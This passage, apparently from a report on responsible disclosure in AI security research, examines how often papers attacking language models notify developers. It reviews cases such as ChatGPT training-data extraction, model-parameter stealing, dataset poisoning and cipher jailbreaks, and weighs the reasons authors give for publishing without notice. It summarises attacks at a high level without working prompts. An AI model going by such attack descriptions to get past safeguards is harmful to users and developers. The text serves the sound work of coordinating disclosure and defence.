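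On the other hand, *FLARE-AI*, which drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations, found that many people who study AI flaws were unaware of the existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Most of the authors in Lent and colleagues' sample who didn't mention notifying developers therefore probably didn't notify them, although "most" is a guess.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this guess. Let d be the share of papers that report notifying the developer, s the share that are silent, and q the share of silent authors who in fact sent a report. The true rate is then:

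d + s × q

Of Koch and colleagues' 23 security papers, four neither reported a disclosure nor explained its absence. If all four teams had told everyone responsible, the rate would rise only from 70% to 87%. All of Lent and colleagues' papers were silent in this way, so their true rate depends entirely on how many of the teams told everyone responsible without reporting it, which nobody has measured.

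The count also depends on which parts of a paper researchers read. At NDSS in 2024, 33 papers mentioned a disclosure, but only 29 had any discussion of ethics by Sri Ramulu and colleagues' definition. At least four papers must therefore have mentioned it elsewhere, such as in the results, and somebody who read only the ethics statements would have missed them. That study's count of 257 may still be off by a few, because only one person coded each of the last 694 papers and the lead author spot-checked 10% of the total.

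### Statements that don't fit "yes" or "no"

Recent attack papers more often mention disclosure, and some state clearly whether developers were notified. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports contacting the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, more than four months before the paper came out in June. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a tool for automatically finding jailbreaks, states that the developers of the commercial models were not notified before submission, but offers to give any of them the attacks on request. *ADVERSA* also states directly that no one was notified.

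An explicit statement that developers were not notified is useful to readers and has a downside for the authors, so it would be better for studies to count papers with such a statement separately from those that don't mention notification. A keyword search could make a worse mistake by counting them as reports of notification. For example, the paragraph in *REPRO* that says nobody was told is headed "Responsible disclosure".

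Papers that attack several companies' models are harder to put in one category. For *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers contacted three companies, with mixed results:

- They emailed a report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, and got no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they had found on papers, and who promised to pass the report on.
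- They sent OpenAI a report through its content form on May 20. Support staff thanked them and forwarded it to the teams responsible.
- They reported the attack to Google twice on May 20, through the feedback tool inside Gemini.

The researchers tried to reach all three companies, and a person at two of them assured the researchers that the report would go to the right place. A study with a yes-or-no question would record this as one "yes". It is more informative to record each company separately and to distinguish sending a report from reaching somebody who can act on it.

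Sometimes authors notify one group and not another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines AI models that recommend nonexistent software packages. On April 29, 2026, its author sent a list of the invented names to the security team of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and to the security firm Socket. Sharing results with the model developers was only planned. This counts as partial disclosure under Koch and colleagues' rule, but would be a "no" in a study of whether AI developers were notified. Yet a registry can help keep attackers from using the names, so the author may well have told the more useful party first. Earlier versions of the paper had also printed some of the names, so someone classifying the paper from its latest version alone could overestimate how much stayed private.

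*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) was disclosed before publication to Microsoft, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the affected model providers. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the attacks no longer worked. Another researcher, Green, had already reported the underlying flaw to the providers in May 2026, but said they had not accepted that it had security implications. A study that looked only at this paper would therefore miss the earlier warning.

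The vaguest statements are the hardest to classify. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its ethics passage consists largely of a promise to "follow responsible disclosure practices" and gives no recipient or date. The authors may have written to OpenAI and Google, or they may have meant only that they took care over what they published. A cautious researcher classifying these statements would put the paper in a separate category and ask the authors.

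These seven papers can't supply a rate, because anyone looking for disclosure statements will overlook the papers that have none.

### How much notice the developer had

None of the three studies recorded how much notice developers had before publication, so an author who wrote to the company the night before posting a preprint counts the same as one who waited 90 days. *Stealing Reasoning Traces* reports notifying the providers "prior to the publication", which could mean either.

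The studies also contain little information about what happened after developers were notified. Koch and colleagues found no paper whose authors, after sending a report, had done anything more to make sure the flaw was fixed. The share of authors who give developers a realistic chance to respond can therefore be no larger than the share who notify them.

Lent and colleagues recommend that authors contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and state clearly in the paper that they did. If authors also gave the date of the first report, readers could calculate the notification window by comparing that date with the preprint's. Adding the date takes one sentence and would make later studies much easier.

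### A count limited to commercial models

The rate for papers that attack commercial models is probably well above the zero that Lent and colleagues found, since it is easy to find recent authors who contacted several companies. It is probably below the 70% for ordinary software flaws, because machine learning conferences rarely ask about disclosure. A fairly simple study could narrow this wide range.

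The researchers would first collect all papers from a given year whose authors tested an attack on a model or product that a company was offering at the time. The search terms should describe attacks and products but not mention disclosure, or the sample will overrepresent authors who wrote about it. Piao and colleagues used a public list of 359 papers on AI security from 2020 to 2024. That list would be a convenient start, but it covers only the four leading security conferences, so the researchers would have to find preprints and papers from machine learning and language conferences elsewhere.

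The researchers would draw a random sample from this collection, preferably with enough papers from each type of venue to compare venues. About 385 papers would give an overall rate accurate to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. About 100 would give a rate accurate to within ten points, which is enough to show whether notifying developers is normal or unusual.

Two people would independently read the first public version and the latest version of each paper, and record whether the authors report notifying each company whose model they attacked. The categories would need to separate a dated report, an undated one, a vague claim, an explicit statement that they did not notify the company, and no mention. The readers should also record whether the attack was new, because a low rate would be much less worrying if most of the authors who told nobody had repeated a jailbreak that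 developers already knew about.

The researchers would then have to ask the authors who didn't say whether they notified the developer, and not all of them would reply. Suppose that of 100 papers, 30 report notifying the developer, 10 report not doing so, and 60 don't mention it. From the papers alone, the true rate could be between 30% and 90%. If half of the 60 author teams answer an email and 12 say they sent a report, the range narrows to between 42% and 72%. Narrowing it further would require an assumption about the 30 teams that didn't reply. Authors who notified a developer are probably more willing to say so, which suggests that the true rate is nearer the lower end.

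If the authors agreed, developers could settle many of these cases by checking whether they had received a report. This would also reveal reports that authors sent but nobody received. However, the records are scattered, and three of the 12 reporting systems that the *FLARE-AI* team compared accept anonymous reports, which nobody could reliably match to a paper. The team's own system produces reports in a standard format that a researcher can send to several developers and public registries at once. If researchers adopt it widely, others could look up when a developer heard about an attack instead of relying on the paper.

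## Papers held back until the developer had been told

Some papers that were held back until the developer had been told include the dates, so readers can compare what each wait achieved. Three papers are the best-known examples. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) extracted pieces of ChatGPT's training data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered some of the internal parameters of models that OpenAI was selling. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could tamper with popular training datasets for as little as $60.

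Three more recent papers each involved several companies. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports a privacy leak that could let one customer of an AI service check whether another had sent a particular prompt. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models reproduced long passages of copyrighted books. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, by Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University, describes a jailbreak of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

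Where a paper gives only a month, the table uses the shortest notice that fits the dates.

| What the attack affected | Found | Reported | Notice before publication | What changed | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's training data | July 11, 2023 | August 30, 2023 | 90 days | OpenAI blocked the reported attack | November 28, 2023 |
| Parameters of OpenAI's and Google's models | 2020, but of practical use only from October 2023 | December 2023 | About 90 days | Both companies made the attack harder | March 11, 2024 |
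| Ten training datasets, and Wikipedia | By August 2022 | No date given | Unknown | Six datasets added a safeguard | February 2023 |
| Privacy of prompts at eight AI services | By October 2024 | October 2024 | At least 93 days | Most services kept customers separate by May 2026 | February 2025 |
| Copyrighted books in four companies' models | August 2025 | September 9, 2025 | At least 114 days | One model disappeared from Claude's interface | January 2026 |
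| Safeguards of three companies' models | By April 2026 | April and May 20, 2026 | At least 104 days | A Google model and Anthropic's next model resisted better | September 2026 |

### From discovery to first report

Researchers found the attack on ChatGPT by accident. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of them noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely on July 11, during work on an unrelated paper. They didn't understand why until July 31, when they compared the output with a public dataset and found long matching passages. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper 30 days later.

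USENIX Security's 2026 rule required authors to report a flaw as soon as they found it, which could mean either date. July 31 seems fairer, because until then the team had only an oddity to report. But if the team had sent OpenAI a short email that day and the draft later, OpenAI would have had another month.

The extra month would have been useful because several other people independently found the same behavior in early August, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. Nasr and colleagues note that these people didn't realize the model was repeating its training data, and that the team hadn't realized it at first either. Anyone who did realize it could have started collecting private information almost four months before the paper came out.

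The team still gave OpenAI the full 90 days. This was reasonable, because OpenAI could block the attack and the people whose contact details might leak had no way to protect themselves.

According to the model-stealing team's timeline, in a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when it realized that the attack would work on commercial models. It built a working version in November and wrote to the companies in December.

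The team also got OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters, and deleted the data afterwards. Asking first protects the researchers' accounts and gives the developer the earliest possible warning, but it also lets the company decide what the researchers may test. Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they could get permission to attack in advance.

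### The two papers of March 2024

While the model-stealing team was waiting, three researchers at the University of Southern California were working on nearly the same result. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected the data for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) from OpenAI's service between February 1 and 19, 2024, about two months after the model-stealing team had written to OpenAI. They posted their paper within days of the other team's, which came out on March 11.

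Each paper describes the other as concurrent work, but seeing the other paper may have persuaded Finlayson and colleagues to post theirs at once. They cite a web page with an access date of March 12, so they were still editing their paper the day after the other came out.

Even so, Finlayson and colleagues nearly published before the team that waited. They needed about six weeks from the start of data collection to publication. If they had started in early January, they could have published in mid-February, before the other team's 90 days were up and before OpenAI had changed anything. A 90-day window is therefore long enough for a rival to start after the developer has been notified, do the experiments and publish first.

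The near-tie also made one of OpenAI's requests less effective. At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues left out a figure for the size of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had confirmed was correct. Finlayson and colleagues then published an estimate of the same quantity for a later version of the model. Their measurements suggested a somewhat higher number, but they rounded it down because developers usually choose round sizes. Nobody confirmed the estimate, so the exact figure stayed secret, but the public had a plausible guess within a week or so.

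The two teams disagreed about whether they had found a flaw. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and focused on defenses. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because it lets customers check whether a company has quietly changed the model they are paying for. They argued that knowing a model's size would not let a competitor copy it, and that companies did not need to change their services. The main text of their paper doesn't mention notifying OpenAI, which is consistent with this view.

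Notifying OpenAI in February might have helped them anyway. A developer that receives two reports of the same attack is the only party that knows two teams are racing to publish. With both teams' consent, OpenAI could have put them in touch or suggested a common publication date, so that neither had to worry about the other publishing first.

Carlini and colleagues seem to have lost little by waiting. They presented their paper as an oral at ICML 2024. Some of its references have access dates of January 30 and February 1, 2024, around when ICML papers are usually due. The team had therefore probably submitted the paper for confidential review, without making the attack public, while Finlayson and colleagues were still collecting their data.

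One near-tie can't show how often researchers who wait to publish are beaten to it, particularly since people remember the close cases. It does support Carlini and colleagues' argument that attackers were also likely to find such a simple attack, even if nobody published it.

### What the developers fixed

Notifying developers first worked best for the model-stealing paper. Google changed its service at the end of the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, eight days before publication. With only 30 days' notice, the paper would have come out before either company had acted, unless the earlier date had made them work faster.

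The changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Finlayson and colleagues argued that their own method would bring the cost back down to a feasible level, and that the more effective defenses would either remove features that customers use or require a new model. OpenAI and Google presumably knew about these trade-offs, but customers could find out about them only once the papers were public.

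Whether ChatGPT's fix worked depended on where someone tried the attack. After the paper came out, 404 Media's reporters couldn't repeat the attack on ChatGPT (*Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*), but The Decoder's reporter still had some success with the underlying model on Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). OpenAI had been notified, but Microsoft was also selling access to the same model.

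The team had warned that blocking its attack would be easy but would not fix the underlying problem, which is that models memorize their training data. Later work supports this. In 2025, the researchers who tested for copyrighted books extracted almost the entire text of two of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of their experiments on eleven such books recovered 10% or less.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9 that they would wait 90 days before publishing. All except xAI acknowledged the report. On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's interface. Companies often retire old models, so this may have been unrelated to the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the attack still worked on some of the systems. The paper came out in January.

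Delaying publication probably hid little from attackers in this case. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 had reproduced text from the tested books without a jailbreak, so an ordinary user could have discovered the problem.

The dataset paper had a more lasting but limited effect. The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets, all from Google or the nonprofit LAION, now come with digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Two of the other datasets already had fingerprints, but almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the fingerprints. So the researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they observed.

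The safeguard can discard harmless images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict check rejects the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless copies that somebody had resized or saved in another format. Some maintainers may reasonably have decided this was too much to lose.

The researchers notified the people who maintained datasets at the time, but couldn't notify those who would build one later. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version also lacked fingerprints, even though the attack was public by then. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged a related weakness before publication, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia changed anything.

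The dataset team also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none. This doesn't prove that nobody had, but other authors could run similar searches, since they need this kind of evidence to decide whether a long wait is safe for users.

Researchers studying prompt privacy found the practice behind the leak at eight of 17 services, seven of which applied it across all customers. They told all eight in October 2024 and published the paper and code in February 2025. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that by May 2026 most services kept accounts or organizations separate. The researchers' warning may have prompted some of these changes, but complaints from other customers or the publicity could have too.

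Fahey asked whether the leak could return through OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many AI services using shared credentials. As with ChatGPT on Azure, people may reach the same model through a company that never received the report. An author who can notify one more company should probably choose the largest reseller.

### What the September 2026 paper kept back

OpenAI answered Rivasseau's report within days and received a full transcript. Google never replied, and Anthropic responded only through one of its researchers.

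The paper then states that "we are not releasing our findings for now", to give the companies time. But anybody can download the paper, which explains the method, gives success rates for each model and prints excerpts of the models' answers. The only thing Rivasseau clearly withheld is the code, which a skilled attacker could do without. It is to stay private until the companies' defenses have made it useless.

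Rivasseau probably wrote the sentence for confidential reviewers and forgot to change it. Rivasseau calls the text a "paper submission" and includes the sections on ethics and open science that security conferences ask for. The sentence would have been true during review but became false when the preprint appeared. By then OpenAI and Google had had at least 104 days' notice and Anthropic at least 124, so the companies had no reason to complain about the timing. But readers could easily believe that the paper reveals less than it does. A dated statement of what is still private, and until when, would prevent this.

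It is also hard to tell what the reports achieved. On June 5 Rivasseau noted that a Gemini model had begun giving shorter, less harmful answers to the attack. By June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which no longer accepts a setting the attack needed. Rivasseau had recommended this change and "would like to believe" the report played a role, but acknowledged that developers were already moving in that direction.

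Google had never replied to the report, yet it changed Gemini. It may have acted on the report without saying so, or it may have improved the model for other reasons. Neither a developer's silence nor a later change to its model is therefore good evidence of whether it acted on a report. With a one-line reply, Rivasseau would have known why the model changed and whether a longer wait was worthwhile.

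### What waiting cost

None of these authors clearly lost credit by waiting. No rival beat the ChatGPT team to its main result, and the preprint drew press attention as soon as it came out. The paper didn't reach a major conference until 2025, when it appeared at ICLR under the slightly different title cited in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). The 90-day wait can't explain most of that delay, but it may have ruled out ICLR's previous round, which would probably have made the paper public before the 90 days ended.

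*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), the final version of the dataset paper, appeared at IEEE S&P more than a year after the preprint. The delay let the authors report which maintainers had added fingerprints and which newer datasets lacked them, so the published paper was more useful than one that only described the attack.

Notifying developers first has other, less obvious drawbacks. The model-stealing team withheld a headline number and could experiment only on models for which it had permission. Rivasseau spent months looking for someone to notify, and by September some of the paper's results were for older models, one of which Anthropic had already scheduled for retirement. A reviewer who wants attacks on current models might hold that against the paper, although the delay was for the companies' benefit.

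These six papers probably make waiting look less risky than it is. An author who badly loses the race to publish may never finish the paper, or may rewrite it as a follow-up to the rival's and leave out the account of the wait. A search for papers that describe a successful wait will miss those cases.

The three best-known papers share three authors, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr, so they partly reflect the habits of one group of researchers. Nine of the model-stealing paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so both companies that had to change their services had employees on the team. Seven of the ChatGPT paper's ten authors had a DeepMind affiliation.

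Researchers like these know whom to write to and can expect an answer. Google's employees also have a reason to be careful with OpenAI, since publishing a competitor's flaw without warning would look like an attack on its business. Rivasseau approached some of the same companies as an outsider and got much less from them. Connections may not fully explain the difference, because many companies treat jailbreaks as less urgent than leaks of private data or of their own secrets.

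The doctoral student with the email assistant attack can't copy these teams' connections but can copy much of what they did. The ChatGPT team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper, which gave the company more to work with than a short description would have. The book researchers stated their waiting period in their first message and kept to it even though only some of the companies had responded. The model-stealing team probably had its paper in confidential review during the wait. If the student does all three, a rival can still publish first, but the company can't delay the paper by not replying.

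## Reasons authors give for publishing without notice

Some authors who publish an attack without telling the developer explain why in the paper. Most of their reasons are reasons not to delay publication. Those reasons don't by themselves justify giving no notice, because an author can email the developer an hour before posting the paper without delaying it.

### The flaw is already public

*ADVERSA*, the jailbreak study from March 2026, says that none of the three companies were notified because "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". This assumes that a company has nothing to learn from a kind of attack already described in the literature. But a company may know about a style of jailbreak without knowing that it works on its newest model. In *ADVERSA*, four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak.

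The author also withheld the exact prompts because they could give attackers "operational uplift". If their wording would help attackers more than the existing literature does, it would probably help the developers too. The author invites other researchers to ask for the prompts but didn't send them to the three companies that could have used them.

A better defense is that reports of familiar flaws waste the developer's time. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* describes maintainers sorting through duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list helps nobody. Yet the Linux kernel documentation still requires people to report these bugs to the maintainers,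 though not in secret. A company that receives hundreds of jailbreaks a week might also prefer a short report, but that doesn't mean it would prefer no report.

*REPRO*, the jailbreak tool paper, promises to notify developers before any future submission that includes "previously unreported attack structures". That threshold is sensible, though the researchers alone decide what counts as unreported. Their offer to share the current attacks on request helps only developers who have seen the paper.

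Other researchers have made the same argument for publishing but notified developers anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends releasing a collection of jailbreaks by arguing that most attack code is already public and that search engines can find the same harmful information. The researchers still shared their results with leading AI companies first. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) concerns the privacy of people Anthropic had interviewed for a public dataset. Its author thought attackers might already have found the method, but reported it to Anthropic, followed up, and withheld the prompts and tools.

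Authors also argue that someone else will soon publish the same result. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that researchers should ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every author publishes because someone else will, nobody waits. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile, and their release helped make it futile.

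Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that a paper makes the biggest difference to attackers of middling ability, since the most capable could discover the method themselves and the least capable can't use it even after reading about it. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), which describes jailbreaks for open-weight models that need few resources, justifies full publication partly by pointing to existing "well-documented jailbreaking methods". Its authors expect the harm to come mostly from attackers with few resources and little understanding of language models. This is meant to be reassuring, but such attackers lack an easy method that needs few resources, and the paper gives them one.

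### No fix exists

The second reason in *Sockpuppetting* is that defending open-weight models against this kind of attack is "genuinely hard". If waiting is meant to let the developer fix the flaw, and the developer can't, it only delays other researchers who might find a defense. The authors know of no published test of existing defenses against attacks like theirs, so publication could well lead to useful work.

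Rivasseau's *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* starts from nearly the same premise, that such flaws are "inherently complex to fix," but treats this as a reason to give the companies more time. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the developer can do anything short of a full fix. A company that hosts its own chatbot usually can, but the developer of an open-weight model often can't.

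A developer that cannot patch a flaw may still be able to warn people about it. Lent and colleagues argue that in such cases users need guidance to reduce the risk or decide to accept it. They give the example of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used for training, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its maintainers took the dataset offline. Companies with models trained on it then had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk that they would produce illegal images, a choice they could make only if they knew about the material.

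The case for publishing is also weaker when there is no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication helps defenders only if a defense is possible and people can afford it. If neither is true, the details mostly help attackers. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the system, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Building owners could at least decide whether to pay for new locks. Users of a flawed AI model may have a cheaper option, since they can often switch to another model.

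The lack of a fix is a good argument against an indefinite wait, but not against a short one with a fixed end.

### The model is open or out of date

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes flaws that researchers planted in open-weight models, and states that "no deployed system was attacked". The decision not to give notice is one of the better-supported ones, because the researchers had made the flawed models themselves and no company was running them. They released the method and the tools for detecting it, but they approve requests for the tampered models case by case. They argue that attackers could easily reproduce the method and that defenders could easily get the details of detection wrong. One objection is that the attack may also work through services that let customers adjust a company's model, and the companies that sell these services might have wanted a warning.

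Open weights alone are a weaker excuse for publishing without notice, because people build live products on downloaded models. Lent and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how to disclose a flaw in a model that nobody maintains, but recommend trying anyway, by emailing the people who wrote the accompanying paper or opening an issue on the site that hosts the model. Issues are usually public, so email is the better first step for an author who wants to give advance notice.

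Sometimes there is no developer left to notify. Lent and colleagues repeat a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues about a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing would let patients make an informed choice, but it would frighten people who can't easily have the device removed. A researcher in this position can tell a computer emergency response team or a trusted group of specialists before deciding whether to tell the public.

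Authors may also say that they tested an old version. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could find publicly known flaws in old versions of WordPress plugins, which add features to websites. The researchers considered it "safe to assume" that developers had since fixed these flaws. That is reasonable for flaws that were already public, but the models also reported other flaws, and the researchers could not review them all thoroughly. They assumed that many were imaginary or no longer relevant, and wrote that they would otherwise have disclosed the valid ones. Some of the unreviewed reports could be real flaws in plugins that people still use.

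The kernel's developers receive many reports of bugs that they have already fixed, so they ask people to check a recent version first. Someone who finds an attack on a retired AI model could likewise try it on the model's replacement. If the attack fails there after a fair number of attempts, the flaw is probably out of date, but if it works, the developer should hear about it.

### There are too many developers to notify

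*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews 15 publications about large efforts to report flaws. It defines disclosure as telling developers about a new flaw, and notification as telling the owners of affected machines about a known one. It considers disclosure large-scale once it involves five or more developers, a number that a paper on commercial chatbots can easily reach.

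Warning the owners of machines is much harder. In one campaign, researchers notified the operators of about 15,000 systems that support internet-connected devices, and only 2.25% of the systems were fixed. Most of the other email campaigns in the review had fix rates between that and about 30%. A campaign about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, reached 57%, but it began three weeks after the flaw made headlines. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos advise against mass emails to machine owners because addresses are often wrong and spam filters catch many of the messages. They think the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for known flaws and warns affected organizations, is a more promising route.

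These results are a good reason not to try to warn everyone who uses an affected model, but they don't excuse an author from writing to the few companies whose models the paper tests. Developers are also easier to reach through a coordinator. When researchers found a flaw in the standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, they first notified at least six companies, and the number rose to 84 with help from CERT/CC. In another case, a list of 13 software makers grew to 19.

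An AI example is *Whisper Leak* (2025), which describes a flaw that affected many AI services. In June 2025 the researchers began notifying 28 providers, with help from Microsoft's security response center, and held the paper until November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. The researchers published even though some other providers had declined to act and several had never answered their repeated messages.

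With a 30-day deadline for everyone, starting at the end of June, the paper would have come out before any of those four companies had acted. With a 90-day deadline, it would have come out before Microsoft's fix. An earlier date might have made the companies work faster, but the wait clearly gave their customers time that immediate publication would not have.

Lent and colleagues point out that language researchers are under pressure to test more and more models, and that contacting each developer personally doesn't scale the way an automated experiment does. But the number of emails depends on the number of companies, which usually grows much more slowly than the number of models. Researchers who can't manage the correspondence for 30 companies could test models from fewer companies, or ask a coordinator for help before they start.

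### Publishing now warns people sooner

*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, May 2026) covered three image generators and 100 harmful requests. Mukhopadhyay defended releasing this small study promptly, arguing that the safety community benefits more from a "promptly disclosed vulnerability" than from "a comprehensive evaluation delayed by six months".

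This may well be right as an argument against spending another six months on experiments, but it has little bearing on a 30-day wait, which would not require any more experiments. Mukhopadhyay notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, though nobody had confirmed a fix when it came out. The paper should therefore not be counted as a defense of publishing without notice, though others could use its reasoning to defend the practice.

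Mukhopadhyay also chose not to propose a defense, because an untested one could give a "misleading impression of solved problems". That is a fair scientific reason, but the paper came with all the jailbreak prompts, so attackers could use them at once while the developers still had to design and test a defense themselves.

The usefulness of a quick public warning depends on who can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking how many more people would start looking for a solution, whether the defenders already knew about the problem, and whether one organization can impose the solution centrally. Only the company that runs a chatbot can change it, and a private email reaches that company as quickly as a preprint does. Publication helps most when users can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting an email assistant from their inbox, or when outsiders can help write the fix.

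The kernel's developers prefer to handle most bugs in public because a small closed group is more likely to overlook legitimate uses of the software and has fewer ways to test a fix. This reasoning also suits a model that volunteers maintain in the open. It is less convincing for a commercial model, because outsiders can test the company's fix but can't help write it.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication has less security value in AI research than in ordinary software security. They were thinking mainly of people misusing AI, such as criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Such misuse is hard to prevent because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. An attack that makes an assistant leak messages is closer to an ordinary software flaw, because a company can change the assistant. Their conclusion therefore applies better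 to jailbreaks that help people cause harm elsewhere than to attacks of this kind.

The case for publishing immediately is strongest when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and users could avoid it if they knew about it, because each day of delay leaves those users exposed. Even then, the author can notify the developer at the same time.

### Notice invites delay, legal pressure or a narrow patch

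A researcher may fear that the company will stall, send a lawyer's letter, or block only the few examples in the report and claim to have solved the problem. Authors may be reluctant to state this fear in print if they still need to use the company's models. The fear has some basis, since Chen and van der Ham-de Vos found cases in which companies refused to cooperate on a schedule even though a national response team was coordinating the disclosure.

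A fixed publication date prevents most of the delay. The *Whisper Leak* researchers didn't need the consent of the providers who ignored them. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos recommend that researchers have an outgoing disclosure policy, a public document stating when and on what terms they will publish. The University of Twente, where both work, has one for its researchers. A company can then see that the deadline is a general rule and not a threat aimed at it. Some developers also limit delay themselves. The kernel's developers will postpone the release of a fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and they don't sign non-disclosure agreements.

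Legal pressure is harder to deal with, because notice gives a company a chance to object while it can still stop the paper. But publishing first doesn't remove the legal risk, and the author may lose the company's safe-harbor protection. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos suggest keeping the first message brief and leaving out some details, partly in case the company responds with legal action. They also expect an outgoing policy to give researchers some protection. If a company has a record of threatening people, the author can report through a coordinator.

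A company can patch a flaw just as narrowly after reading a published paper as after receiving a private report. Giving notice lets the author check for this before publishing. The author can explain the general weakness to the company, hold back a few variations of the attack, and try them once the company says it has fixed the flaw. If the variations still work, the paper can report that the patch failed. An author who publishes first has to leave that result for a later paper, which readers may never see.

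### Telling a good reason from a convenient one

A reason for publishing without first telling the developer concerns the flaw if it would still hold for an author with no deadline and no rivals. Otherwise, it mainly serves the author's schedule.

| Situation | Without a deadline or rivals, would it still make sense to give no advance notice? |
| --- | --- |
| The authors attacked only models that they had trained or altered themselves | Yes, unless the method also threatens a live service |
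| The developer no longer exists | Yes, though a response team may be able to help users |
| The flaw was already public, and the authors found that it no longer works on the current version | Yes |
| Attackers are using the flaw, and users can protect themselves | Yes, but the developer should get a report the same day |
| A familiar jailbreak works on a current commercial model | No, because the developer may not know that its safeguards fail |
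| The flaw has no full fix | No, if the developer can limit the damage or warn customers |
| The flaw affects dozens of companies | No for the companies whose models the authors tested, yes for everyone else |

*ADVERSA* fails this test, although its 15 conversations probably did little harm. The test also does not cover motives. The author worked alone without funding and may have believed that the companies would not care. *REPRO* fails more clearly, because it promises to notify developers in future and describes no obstacle to doing so this time.

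An author may have a real interest in publishing quickly, for example because a job application is due next week. Saying so would be more honest than claiming that notice would have been useless, and it would let reviewers weigh the author's interest against the risk to users.

The doctoral student with the email assistant attack could give several of these reasons. Prompt injection is a well-known kind of flaw, nobody has a complete fix for it, and other companies' assistants may have the same weakness. But without the conference deadline and the two rival groups, the student would have no good reason to withhold the attack from the company, which could at least limit the damage.

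## Ways to claim credit before publishing the details

The student faces a deadline and rivals but can still warn the company and keep some claim to the result. The options range from sending an email three weeks earlier to building a clearinghouse for the whole industry. None guarantees credit for being first, and some protect the author much better than they protect users.

### Start the window when the attack works

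The simplest arrangement is to start the notification window while the authors are still writing. They email the developer as soon as the attack clearly works, name a publication date, and send the draft when it is ready. For the student, who can do this on September 1, a 30-day window delays the finished paper by only six days. If academics copy the shorter windows that Anthropic and Project Zero are adopting for software, many papers will not be delayed.

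The first email can be short, as long as the developer can act on it. Developers told the *FLARE-AI* team that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher reached it (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the researcher's location, since laws differ between places. Organizations that receive reports also want to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, which helps them decide which reports to look at first. Of the 12 reporting systems the team compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question, so an author should put the planned publication date in the email whether or not a form has a space for it.

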